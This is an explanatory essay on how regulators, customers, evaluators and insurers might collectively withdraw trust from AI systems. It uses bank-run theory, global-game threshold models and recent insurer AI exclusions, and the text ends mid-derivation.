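# Sudden collective withdrawal of institutional trust from AI systems: thresholds, herding and recalls

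## Trust in AI systems as a decision several institutions make at once

Sudden collective withdrawal of trust from an AI system occurs when many of the organisations that keep it in use stop trusting it within a short time. A hospital diagnostic tool, for instance, needs a regulator that permits it, a hospital that pays for it, a testing body whose results the hospital believes, and an insurer that will cover harm to patients. Any of these institutions can withdraw its support, and each has some reason to watch the others. Economists have studied a similar situation in banking for decades, where depositors who would otherwise leave their money in the bank rush to take it out because they expect everyone else to do so.

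Trust here means an institution's revocable decision to license, buy, certify, insure or otherwise rely on an AI system, and withdrawal means reversing that decision. Researchers often use the word for an attitude or habit that changes by degrees. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) adopts the standard definition from management research, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor it, and gives each member of the public a trust score that rises and falls. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as the extent to which users stop checking a system. A licence, by contrast, is mostly either in force or not. An official can doubt a system for a year and leave its licence alone, then revoke it in a week when nothing has changed except what other institutions have done.

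| Institution | What it can grant | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Legal permission to sell or use the system | The permission, by a ban, suspension or recall order |
| Business customer | Revenue, data and a place in daily work | The contract, by cancelling or not renewing |
| Evaluator (testing laboratory, auditor, rating body) | A test report, certificate or rating | The certificate, or some of the rating |
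| Insurer | Cover for losses that the system causes | The cover, by an exclusion or a refusal to renew |

The exact powers of these institutions vary by country, sector and contract, but only a regulator can ban a product and so force customers to stop using it, whatever they think of it. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes insurance as a layer that absorbs the losses remaining when even a compliant system fails, so when an insurer withdraws cover, the customer bears those losses itself. An evaluator can only supply information, and good information costs money. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a game-theoretic study, commentators must either pay to investigate a developer's claims or risk recommending the wrong product.

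### The bank run

A bank takes money that its customers may want back tomorrow and invests it in projects that pay off much later. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this arrangement serves a real need but can collapse even when none of the bank's loans are bad.

The numbers in this example come from a simplified model in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007). A hundred depositors each put 1 into a bank, which buys an asset that returns 1 per unit if sold early and 2 if held to the end. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and the bank cannot verify it afterwards. Someone who held the asset alone would get 1 if they needed the money early and 2 if they could wait. The bank narrows that gap by offering 1.28 early or about 1.81 late, which sufficiently cautious depositors prefer.

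The bank can keep this promise as long as only the depositors who need their money early withdraw early. Twenty-five early withdrawals cost 25 × 1.28 = 32. The remaining 68 units double to 136, which gives each of the 75 patient depositors about 1.81. They wait because this is more than the 1.28 they would get by withdrawing early.

If everyone asks for their money early, the claims add up to 128 but the assets fetch only 100. The bank can pay 78 people in full and has almost nothing left for the other 22. A patient depositor who expects this should join the queue, because waiting would bring nothing. A patient depositor who expects the others to wait should wait too. Either expectation comes true once everybody holds it. Economists call such a self-confirming pattern an equilibrium. With the same assets and customers, this bank has a good equilibrium, in which patient depositors wait, and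 a bad one, in which everyone runs.

If a fraction f of all depositors leaves early, each one who waits receives 2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f), which is 1.81 when a quarter leave, 1.44 when half leave and 0.32 when three quarters leave. The tipping point is f = 0.5625, where waiting pays 1.28, the same as leaving early. Since 25 of the 100 depositors leave in any case, a run becomes self-fulfilling once depositors expect about 32 of the 75 patient ones to leave too.

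One party's withdrawal makes withdrawal more attractive to the others, a property called strategic complementarity. A run is a joint withdrawal that happens at least partly because each party expects others to withdraw.

A bank run takes more than mild worry. Someone who expects 27 per cent of depositors to withdraw still prefers to wait, so nearly everybody's expectations have to shift sharply at the same time. Diamond concludes that this takes a public signal, meaning something that almost all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story about the bank can be enough even if many readers know it is wrong, because they cannot count on the other readers knowing. Diamond and Dybvig add a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, and even sunspots, if enough people believe they matter.

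The bank could prevent runs by paying depositors who withdraw early only 1, but then it would offer nothing they could not get by holding the asset themselves. Paying them more makes the bank useful but also exposes it to runs. Something similar probably holds for AI. A hospital is more willing to try a new tool if it can cancel, and a regulator that could never revoke a licence would grant fewer of them.

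### From the bank to the AI system

Diamond and Dybvig close with a case that resembles an AI provider more closely than a bank does. A firm with long-lived equipment finances itself with very short loans. One lender expects the others to refuse renewal, so it refuses too, and a firm that could have repaid everyone fails. AI providers also spend on assets that take years to pay off, and they depend on contracts, policies and certificates that must be renewed. This rough comparison applies banking theory, and nobody has estimated it from data on AI systems.

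| In the bank | Around an AI system |
|---|---|
| Depositor | Regulator, business customer, evaluator or insurer |
| Deposit | Licence, contract, certificate or policy |
| The 25 who need cash early | Institutions that leave for reasons of their own, such as a budget cut |
| Asset that pays 2 only if held to the end | Spending on training, integration and support, which pays off only with continued use |
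| 1.28 for leaving early | An orderly move to a substitute, and no blame for having stayed too long |
| Nothing for waiting through a run | A product without updates, insurance or legal standing |
| Assets exhausted at the 79th withdrawal | Shutdown after the loss of too many supporters |

The last row describes the strength of an AI system, written θ, which is the share of its supporting institutions it can lose and still be viable. Strength is different from safety, since a carefully built product with three customers may not survive losing one of them, while a carelessly built one with thousands may survive losing half.

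The bank model fits AI systems poorly in several ways, and the most serious problem concerns money. In the model, each early withdrawal takes 1.28 from a fund that held 1 per depositor, which leaves less for those who wait. A hospital that cancels an AI contract takes nothing from other hospitals, and may even help them if the provider now has spare computing capacity and a reason to offer discounts. Economists speak of strategic substitutes when one party's withdrawal makes staying more attractive to the others, and in that situation the fear that others will leave gives no one a reason to leave. A run requires complementarity, where each withdrawal makes staying less attractive. The shared fund guarantees this in the bank model, but anyone applying the model to AI systems has to show where it comes from. The nearest thing to a shared fund is perhaps the money a provider has for compensation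 after an accident, where early claimants may collect and late ones may not.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank serves depositors in random order until the money runs out, so a place in line can be worth the whole deposit. Institutions withdrawing trust from an AI system do not form a literal queue. A customer tied to a notice period cannot act as quickly as a depositor, and neither can a regulator that must hear objections first. For many institutions, leaving third rather than tenth would matter little.

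The depositors in the model are also all alike, and each is too small to make the bank fail alone. An AI system may depend on one national regulator, one cloud provider and a few large customers. A party of that size does not have to guess whether the system will survive, because its own decision may determine the outcome. A few institutions can also talk to each other directly, which might calm a panic that a crowd of strangers could not stop, or might spread one faster.

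Regulators fit the role of depositor badly. A depositor wants the larger sum of money, but a regulator has a statute to carry out, which may oblige it to act against a dangerous product whatever everyone else does. Modellers who include a regulator must therefore invent a payoff for it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a three-way game among users, developers and regulators, assumes that regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI. On that assumption alone, regulators always do better by not enforcing the rules. The paper also examines two changes: a reward for catching unsafe developers, and users who withhold trust when the regulator has a bad reputation. A regulator whose funding depended on adoption would be about the last party to withdraw, while one that feared blame for an accident might be the first. Which description fits a given agency is an empirical question that the bank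 model does not help answer.

### Three causes that look alike

Suppose a regulator, eleven hospitals and an insurer all drop the same diagnostic tool in one week. This would not necessarily be a run, even if it looked like one.

Institutions that withdraw at the same time may have met a common shock, meaning news that would lead each one to withdraw regardless of what the others did. AI makes such shocks likely because many products share one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular uses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) shows that when many AI agents run on the same model, part of the worst-case loss remains no matter how many agents share the tasks, because they all have the same flaw. Buyers of ten different products could then have the same reason to stop using them on the same day.

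Institutions that withdraw trust from an AI system together may have learned from each other. An institution that knows little about a system can reasonably treat a better-informed institution's withdrawal as evidence. *Bank Runs*, a set of lecture notes on the banking literature, describes a 1988 model by Chari and Jagannathan in which uninformed depositors look at the length of the queue. They can't tell whether the people in it have had bad news or just need cash, so they sometimes withdraw from a healthy bank. In an information cascade, later parties copy earlier ones and disregard their own evidence.

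With strategic complementarity, an institution can abandon a system without changing its opinion of it. A hospital might still think a tool works but stop using it because other institutions are abandoning it, which will soon make it less valuable to the hospital.

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) warns that a widely publicised failure at an AI vendor could set off a run on any bank publicly known to depend on that vendor. The bank's customers might be reacting to real damage, inferring something from other people's withdrawals, or trying to withdraw before others do, and a real episode can mix all three. The paper simulates this channel only indirectly and leaves it as an extension.

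When a common shock reveals that a product is dangerous, mass withdrawal is oversight working as it should, and a rule that slowed it would do harm. But a run on a sound system destroys something useful.

Bad news before a withdrawal does not show what caused it. Gorton found in 1988 that runs on American banks had regularly followed a worsening in the banks' condition, and many economists took this as evidence against panic. As *Bank Runs* recounts, Goldstein later replied that panic should be expected at weak banks in particular, because complementarity amplifies bad news. A recall that follows an accident is likewise consistent with all three causes.

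Better evidence would come from cases where the causes imply different behaviour. One is a large customer leaving for an unrelated reason, such as its own bankruptcy. Its exit carries no information about the system's quality, so nobody should follow under a common shock or learning, but some should under complementarity because the system has still lost support. Another is a public announcement of test results that every institution had already read in private. It adds no evidence about the product, so it can matter only by showing each institution what the others know. A third test would compare two systems that receive equally bad news but differ greatly in how much a customer would lose by staying after the others leave. Institutions that respond only to the news should leave both at the same rate. *Bank Runs* derives the banking version of this test, in which withdrawals should react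 more strongly to poor results at banks with a wider gap between what they promise early leavers and what their assets would sell for.

Experiments are possible too, though so far they have studied adoption rather than withdrawal. Cullen (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms and told a random half how many competitors had adopted AI and robotics. Most firms had guessed too low. The correction increased their plans to adopt robotics but had no significant effect on their plans for AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review, *Innovation Without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), a later study in 12 European Union countries, found that firms were more willing to adopt AI after learning that domestic competitors used it. Learning that foreign competitors used it had no such effect, even when they competed for the same customers. Competition alone does not easily explain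 this difference. Firms may also be learning from domestic rivals, whose choices they regard as better evidence of what works at home.

*Strategic Network Abandonment* (2025) is the closest test for exits. It compared the order in which members left Reddit groups, Stack Exchange communities and cryptocurrency projects with the order implied by a model of complementarity. At intermediate strengths of complementarity, the model predicted the order better than every benchmark, including measures of how central each member was at the start. The same method would work on a record of which institutions dropped a product and when, although the networks studied were not AI systems and their members were not regulators or insurers.

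### What researchers have modelled so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a global-game model of institutions deciding whether to keep trusting an AI system. A global game is a coordination game in which each player observes the underlying state with a small private error. This error often leaves a single equilibrium where the plain bank model has two.

Global games about AI exist, but they put AI in the depositor's place, deciding whether to withdraw from a bank or fund. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use one to argue that AI investors make financial crises faster and more severe. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues have AI agents decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. When fundamentals were middling and visible to all, language-model agents formed different beliefs about one another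 and only some withdrew. When they received slightly different private signals, they settled close to the cutoff that theory predicts. In 77 per cent of the simulated bank runs in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), the bank failed although it would have survived if participants had stayed.

Models in which people choose whether to use AI contain tipping points, but mostly for adoption rather than withdrawal. In *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026), doctors imitate their colleagues, and if too few reorganise their work around a new tool, the whole group drifts towards using it only for small conveniences. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* comes closer to describing a run by business customers. In its simulation, panic spreads among firms after an AI incident and insurance payments dampen it, but there are no regulators or evaluators who might withdraw for their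 own reasons. Lai and colleagues model public opinion as a feedback between trust and controversy. They find that a highly trusted system can still be fragile, because recovery from a shock depends on the strength of that feedback and not on the level of trust.

By contrast, *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) looked for an abrupt shift among simulated users who copy one another's reliance on AI, and found that reliance changed smoothly as the influence of other people's behaviour grew. The outcome was the same whether users began with high or low trust. Reliance jumped abruptly only in a simplified mathematical version of the model, and only when users influenced one another strongly.

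## Why one institution's withdrawal pushes others to withdraw

Institutions that use an AI system don't draw on a shared fund as a bank's depositors do, so one institution's withdrawal encourages others to withdraw only if it changes their situation in some other way.

An institution's gain from staying is what it gets by staying minus what it gets by leaving. If this gain falls as A, the share of other institutions that have withdrawn, rises, the decisions to withdraw are strategic complements. If the gain rises with A, they are strategic substitutes.

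Suppose the gain from staying is 4 − 6A + sA, where the numbers are invented. The 4 is the advantage of staying when everyone else stays. The 6A is the harm departures cause those who remain, such as worse support, and sA is the benefit, such as cheaper service.

| s | Gain if nobody else leaves | Gain if half leave | Gain if all leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
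| 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

With s = 1, the gain from staying is 4 − 5A, which falls to zero at A = 0.8. An institution that expects more than 80 per cent of the others to leave should therefore leave too. With s = 6, the harm and the benefit cancel, so an institution's decision no longer depends on what the others do. With s = 8, the decisions are strategic substitutes, and a rumour that others are leaving is a reason to stay.

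Complementarity makes a run possible only if it is strong enough to eliminate the gain from staying. With s = 3, every departure makes staying less attractive, but the gain is still 1 when everyone else has gone, so leaving is not justified whatever an institution believes the others will do. If bad news about the product cut the 4 to 2, the gain would reach zero at A = 2/3 and a run would become possible.

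### Shared costs, blame and contracts

An AI provider spends about the same on updates, security and connections to hospital record systems whether it serves ten hospitals or twenty. If this work costs $1 million a year, twenty hospitals can cover it for $50,000 each. If ten leave, the remaining ten must pay $100,000 each or accept less support.

The closest evidence comes from banks that adopted AI. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, studied 809 American financial institutions between 2018 and 2025, and counted a bank as an adopter if its securities filings mentioned generative AI. Moving from no adopters to all adopters among banks of similar size was associated with a return on equity about 0.68 percentage points higher. Kikuchi attributes this to early adopters developing standard interfaces and methods that followers can reuse.

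Kikuchi calls this strategic complementarity, but the estimate does not pass the test above. The statistical model assigns a bank the same benefit from its peers' adoption whether or not the bank uses AI itself. Complementarity requires the benefit to be larger for users than for non-users, because otherwise it doesn't affect a bank's choice to use AI. The study also covers adoption, and withdrawal may not work the same way. An interface that one bank built keeps working after that bank cancels its contract. Support that someone must pay for every year is more vulnerable to cancellations, but Kikuchi did not measure it.

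Withdrawals also expose the institutions that stay to more blame. Courts often compare a defendant's precautions with common practice in its trade, and each withdrawal changes that practice. If eleven of twelve hospitals use a tool, an injured patient's lawyer has to challenge a normal practice. Once eleven have dropped it, the lawyer can ask the twelfth what it thought the others had noticed. A hospital can also be blamed if it drops a useful tool and then misses cancers, but that blame is easier to bear when others have dropped the tool too. Both effects make staying less attractive as A rises.

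The evidence for this channel is thin. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a count by the insurance broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 137 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told the magazine that most of the litigation has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. Those suits are mainly about how companies built, used or described AI, and hardly about whether they kept using it after others had stopped. Legal risk that grows for all institutions at once is a common shock, rather than an effect of one institution's withdrawal on the others.

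Contracts can spread a withdrawal more directly. A large buyer that bans a system can require its suppliers to stop using it too. A supplier that cannot afford one set of tools for that buyer and another for everyone else may drop the system altogether, then impose the same condition on its subcontractors. The best-documented example is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

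This channel is strong where it applies, but it puts no pressure on firms that sell nothing to the buyer, and a supplier that values the AI system more than the contract can give up the contract. The channel also depends little on what suppliers expect others to do. A supplier that withdraws because its contract requires it would do so even if it expected nobody else to withdraw, so a wave of such withdrawals need not be a run.

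### How insurers withdrew cover

There is a detailed record of insurers pulling back from AI together, though they have mostly excluded a whole technology from coverage rather than particular systems. When an insurer excludes AI, its customers gain less from using the technology, and the exclusion may also influence other insurers.

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't exclude them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, says lawyers call this "silent AI" and compares it with the "silent cyber" cover that insurers found in their policies twenty years ago. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a report with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI found the exposure concentrated in four kinds of policy: cyber, general liability, directors' and officers' insurance, and cover for technology companies'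 professional mistakes.

The American insurer W. R. Berkley was early to introduce what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion, for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. Insurance Journal reports that it removes cover not only for faulty software but also for a company's AI policies and procedures and for any breach of duty in using AI. A director whom shareholders sued for keeping a dangerous tool too long might therefore have no cover, which would give directors more reason to withdraw a tool to avoid blame. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that a policyholder may not know which of its automated systems count as AI under such a clause.

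In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI was a minor part of a product. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions yet but wanted them available as claims grew. It also told Illinois officials that generative AI claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

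Standard wording made exclusion much easier. Verisk, a data company, owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms on which most American general liability insurers build their policies. Its optional generative AI exclusions took effect in January 2026:

| Form | What it removes from a general liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
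| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which covers chatbots, image generators and coding tools. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported that Verisk expected insurers to adopt the forms quickly.

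Insurers filed generative AI exclusions quickly. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these records, 2,369 were in force. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites reporting by The Information that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had sought exclusions, and that state regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests.

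The count can overstate adoption because an insurer that files one form in forty states adds forty records, and because an insurer can have a form in force without attaching it to any policy. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

Where an insurer attaches the broadest form of the exclusion, even a small use of AI can put cover at risk. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Using AI less would not reliably restore cover, so the contractor's only safe course is to stop using it.

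Contractors' use of AI grew while insurers were filing exclusions. In a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders that Rosanes cites, 38 per cent of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17 per cent in 2025. This suggests that losing cover has had little effect on customers so far, though some may not have noticed the exclusion. The effect could be stronger after a court upholds an insurer's denial of a large claim.

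### Did insurers copy one another?

Insurers gave similar reasons for pulling back. Lyons describes a factory whose AI vision system passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. Insurers have little loss history to use in pricing that risk. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure at a shared supplier. An insurer would have this problem even if no competitor had excluded AI from its coverage.

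If this was a common shock, it was unusual because no disaster set it off. The Financial Times report mentioned a $110 million defamation suit against Google and a £20 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, but these were separate incidents of different kinds. As late as October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The insurers did share a lack of data.

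The timing also fits a common cause. ISO published its forms in July 2025 and insurers began filing them a month later, before the Financial Times report appeared. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026, just after the forms took effect. McMullin calls the forms "the spark of this AI exclusion boom". PYMNTS cites an estimate that about 82 per cent of American property and casualty policies are based on ISO wording, so many insurers could file the same exclusion in the same month without watching each other. No market authority ordered the exclusions either. Lloyd's of London once required policies to say clearly whether they covered cyber losses, but Insurance Business' *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage* found no equivalent rule for AI.

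Insurers have reasons to care what their competitors exclude. McMullin points out that an aggressive exclusion makes a policy less attractive to buyers. This is a large disadvantage for an insurer if no competitor has such an exclusion, but a small one if they all do.

An insurer that keeps silent cover may also attract riskier customers. Suppose ten insurers each have 1,000 customers, 100 of whom depend heavily on AI. If nine of the insurers exclude AI and a third of their AI-dependent customers move to the tenth, it will have 400 such customers instead of 100, all paying premiums set without AI in mind. A failure in one widely used model could then cost it four times as much as before, so it has a stronger reason to exclude AI than it had when the others covered AI.

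If the tenth insurer can price the risk, however, the 300 newcomers are profitable business, and its competitors' withdrawal is a reason to stay. The lack of loss data therefore gives every insurer its own reason to exclude AI and also makes each exclusion more likely to encourage others.

Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have begun to write AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions. Both groups have only a short record of AI claims to work from. The difference may be due to the ready-made American forms or to the two countries' liability laws.

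On this evidence, a shared problem and shared wording are enough to explain most of the American filings, and copying is plausible but unproven. The filing records could help show whether insurers copied each other. After adjusting for how fast each state's regulator works, an insurer that copies should file sooner in states where its main competitors have already filed than in states where they have not. The lack of loss data could not produce that pattern, because it is the same in both groups of states.

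### Forces that reward staying

The clearest case of institutions gaining from others' withdrawal is also in insurance. Munich Re and startups including Armilla, Corgi and Embroker sell standalone AI liability policies, with limits that PYMNTS puts at $2 million to $50 million. Established reinsurers, which insure other insurers, back some of this cover. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) lists Swiss Re among Armilla's backers. In October 2026 a startup named Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). In November Cowbell launched a policy for small American firms. Its triggers include an AI tool exceeding its authority or producing unsafe output, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026).

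Insurers may also imitate each other in adding AI cover. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reported in September that CFC had added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy after Beazley made a similar move.

The new policies replace only part of what the exclusions remove. A $50 million limit is small compared with the losses Kalinich had in mind. In August 2026 Rosanes found no replacement from an "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer. Cowbell's policy is non-admitted too. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber cover when ISO excluded cyber risk. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but not events that could affect many customers at once, so cover may be missing when a shared model fails. An insurer that stays may also be charging too little. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that critics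 have documented insurers in other markets underpricing risk to win customers.

The same competitive logic applies to businesses that use AI. If a tool saves a bank money and the bank's competitors give it up, the bank can undercut them, which economists call business-stealing. Kikuchi weighed this effect against the spread of knowledge. The estimate for banks was positive, which means business-stealing was the weaker effect overall. It may be stronger among firms that compete for the same few customers and learn little from each other.

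Regulators have their own reason to hold back, because they can benefit from another country's caution. Suppose one country suspends a medical tool and the provider repairs it to get back into that market. If the provider ships the repair everywhere, a second country gets a safer tool without disrupting its hospitals, along with the results of an investigation it didn't pay for. The first suspension therefore weakens the second regulator's case for suspending. This holds only if the provider does not limit the repair to one country and the second regulator can defend waiting. The incentive to wait also competes with regulators' tendency to imitate each other.

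Switching costs protect a system differently, by raising the gain from staying by the same amount however many others have left. This makes a run harder but doesn't remove the complementarity. In the example with s = 1, a switching cost of 2 turns the gain into 6 − 5A, which is still 1 when everyone else has left. These costs can be large. Kikuchi estimates that adopting generative AI lowered banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points in the short run (5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones). Changing providers probably costs less than adopting AI for the first time, but if smaller institutions are again hit harder, they would be the slowest to leave.

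Switching costs can also change during a withdrawal. They may fall if the first customers to leave build data-transfer tools that later ones can use. They will rise if the alternative provider has room for only a few new customers, which makes leaving late less attractive. But customers who foresee the shortage have a reason to leave early, much as depositors want to be near the front of the queue.

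Discounts and spare capacity are the main reasons one institution's withdrawal can make others more likely to stay. Serving one more customer costs the provider little compared with what it has already spent, so after a large customer leaves, the provider can cut prices sharply and still earn something. The departure also frees capacity, which may give the remaining customers faster service.

A provider can keep this up only while it has money. Suppose it offers generous discounts (s = 8) until half its customers have left, then runs short of cash and s drops to 1. Until then, each departure raises the gain from staying, which climbs from 4 to 5. When the discounts end, the gain falls to 1.5, and it reaches zero once 80 per cent of customers have left. Customers who judged the system's strength by how well it survived the first departures would have been most confident just before the discounts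 stopped.

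## How a withdrawal threshold arises in a global game

Strong complementarity makes a run possible but, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank model, does not determine when one will happen. Global games narrow this down by dropping the assumption that everybody knows exactly how strong the bank is.

### Two investors and a small error

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993 with an example that Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use to explain the method. Two investors each decide whether to put money into a project of quality θ. An investor who stays out gets 0, and one who invests needs company to do well:

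| | The other invests | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both investors know θ exactly. If θ is above 1, an investor profits even by investing alone, and if it is below 0, an investor loses money even if the other invests too. In between, each investor should do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria. At θ = 0.8, both would gain 0.8 by investing together, but an investor who expects the other to stay out would lose 0.2 by investing.

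Now suppose each investor sees θ with a private, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. An investor whose reading is 0.05 thinks the project is probably worth a little. But there is a 36 per cent chance that the other investor's reading is below 0, in which case the other will certainly stay out. Investing is therefore worth at most 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31.

The same calculation rules out investing at any reading below about 0.15. Both investors can work this out, so an investor with a reading of 0.2 must allow for the chance that the other's reading is below 0.15, and should stay out too. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the limit to 0.25, 0.31, 0.36 and eventually 0.5. Similar reasoning, starting from readings above 1, where investing is certain, lowers the limit above which an investor should invest to 0.85, 0.75, 0.69, 0.64 and eventually 0.5. The only strategy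 left is to invest above 0.5 and stay out below it.

The cutoff is 0.5 because an investor whose reading is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower. The expected payoff from investing is then the reading minus 0.5, which is zero when the reading is 0.5. The size of the error doesn't affect this calculation, so an error of 0.0001 gives the same cutoff as an error of 0.1. Even if both investors are sure that the project is worth more than 0, and each is sure that the other knows it, some doubt remains at a further layer of beliefs about each other's beliefs, and that doubt is enough to start the reasoning.

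Both investors would gain from investing together at any θ above 0, but in the single equilibrium neither invests when θ is between 0 and 0.5.

### Treating every share as equally likely

The cutoff stays at 0.5 when there are many investors and each one's payoff rises with the share of the others who invest. Morris and Shin explain this by looking at what an investor at the cutoff believes the others will do.

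An institution that knows only its own reading cannot tell how that reading ranks among everyone's, and could as easily be the most pessimistic as the most optimistic. If every institution with a lower reading withdraws, this institution considers any share of withdrawals between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. Morris and Shin call this a Laplacian belief, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed giving equal probability to outcomes about which one knows nothing.

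The Laplacian belief, which treats every share of withdrawals as equally likely, is accurate only for an institution exactly at the cutoff. An institution whose reading of the system's strength is well above the cutoff should expect most of the others to stay. But Morris and Shin show that an institution that always uses this belief still makes the right decision, because the errors never change which action is better. So officials don't need to reason endlessly about each other's reasoning. They only have to estimate the system's strength and pick the option that is better under the Laplacian belief.

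### The threshold for an AI system

*Morris-Shin and Global Games* (Angeletos, 2004) sets out the standard global game with many small players, who decide whether to attack something such as a fixed exchange rate, which collapses if the share of players attacking reaches its strength. The same mathematics can describe institutions deciding whether to keep relying on an AI system, though the theory is borrowed and the numbers below are invented.

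An institution that withdraws gets 0. One that stays gets b if the system survives and loses c if it fails. The system fails when the share of institutions withdrawing, A, reaches the system's strength, θ. Each institution observes θ with a private error of standard deviation σ and has no other information about it. The threshold follows in four steps, which use Φ(u), the probability that a standard normal variable is below u.

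1. Institutions withdraw if their reading is at or below some cutoff x\*. At true strength θ, the share with readings that low is A = Φ((x\* − θ)/σ).
2. This share falls as θ rises, so it equals θ at only one point, the threshold θ\*. There, Φ((x\* − θ\*)/σ) = θ\*. Weaker systems fail and stronger ones survive.
3. An institution whose reading is exactly x\* puts the chance of failure at Φ((θ\* − x\*)/σ). Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this is 1 − θ\*.
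4. That institution must be indifferent between staying and leaving, which requires a chance of failure of b/(b + c). Setting this equal to 1 − θ\* gives θ\* = c/(b + c).

Assuming that every share of withdrawals is equally likely, the Laplacian shortcut, gives the same formula. A system of strength θ then survives with probability θ, so staying is worth bθ − c(1 − θ), which is positive only when θ is above c/(b + c).

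Suppose staying with a surviving system is worth 1 and being left with a failed one costs 3. The threshold is then 3/4, so a system that could survive losing 70 per cent of its supporters still falls. With a private error of 0.05, institutions withdraw if their reading is below about 0.78:

| True strength | Share withdrawing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% | Survives |
| 0.80 | 37% | Survives |
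| 0.76 | 68% | Survives |
| 0.74 | 81% | Fails |
| 0.70 | 95% | Fails |

If every institution stayed with the system of strength 0.70, each would get 1. Instead 95 per cent of them leave and get nothing, and the rest lose 3.

The size of the private error affects how abrupt the change is, but not where it happens. With an error of 0.01, almost nobody leaves a system of strength 0.80 and almost everybody leaves one of strength 0.70. The institutions in this model decide once and at the same time, so the model compares systems of different strengths and doesn't describe how one system declines over time.

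The derivation also requires both that a system could be too weak to survive even with everyone's support and that it could be strong enough to survive with nobody's, perhaps because a rich parent company would keep it running at a loss. Without the second possibility, nothing would rule out an equilibrium in which everyone always withdraws.

The threshold depends on how much an institution loses by staying if the system fails, compared with how much it gains by staying if the system survives. If the loss is 1 instead of 3, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and if the loss is 9, it rises to 0.9. A better alternative protects each institution better, but it also raises the threshold, which makes the system easier to bring down. If a new competitor makes leaving worth 0.5 more than before, staying gains only 0.5 relative to leaving if the system survives and loses 3.5 if it fails, so the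 threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875.

Morris and Shin find the same tension in lending. More collateral lets a lender recover more if a project fails, but it also widens the range of conditions in which lenders pull out and cause the failure.

### Why public news has more force

So far each institution has had only its own private reading. In practice they also share information, such as a published test result or a regulator's statement about an accident. Suppose such a public signal has the value z and an error with standard deviation σ_z, while private readings have an error of σ_x. The threshold now depends on z, and adapting Angeletos's derivation to the AI payoffs gives

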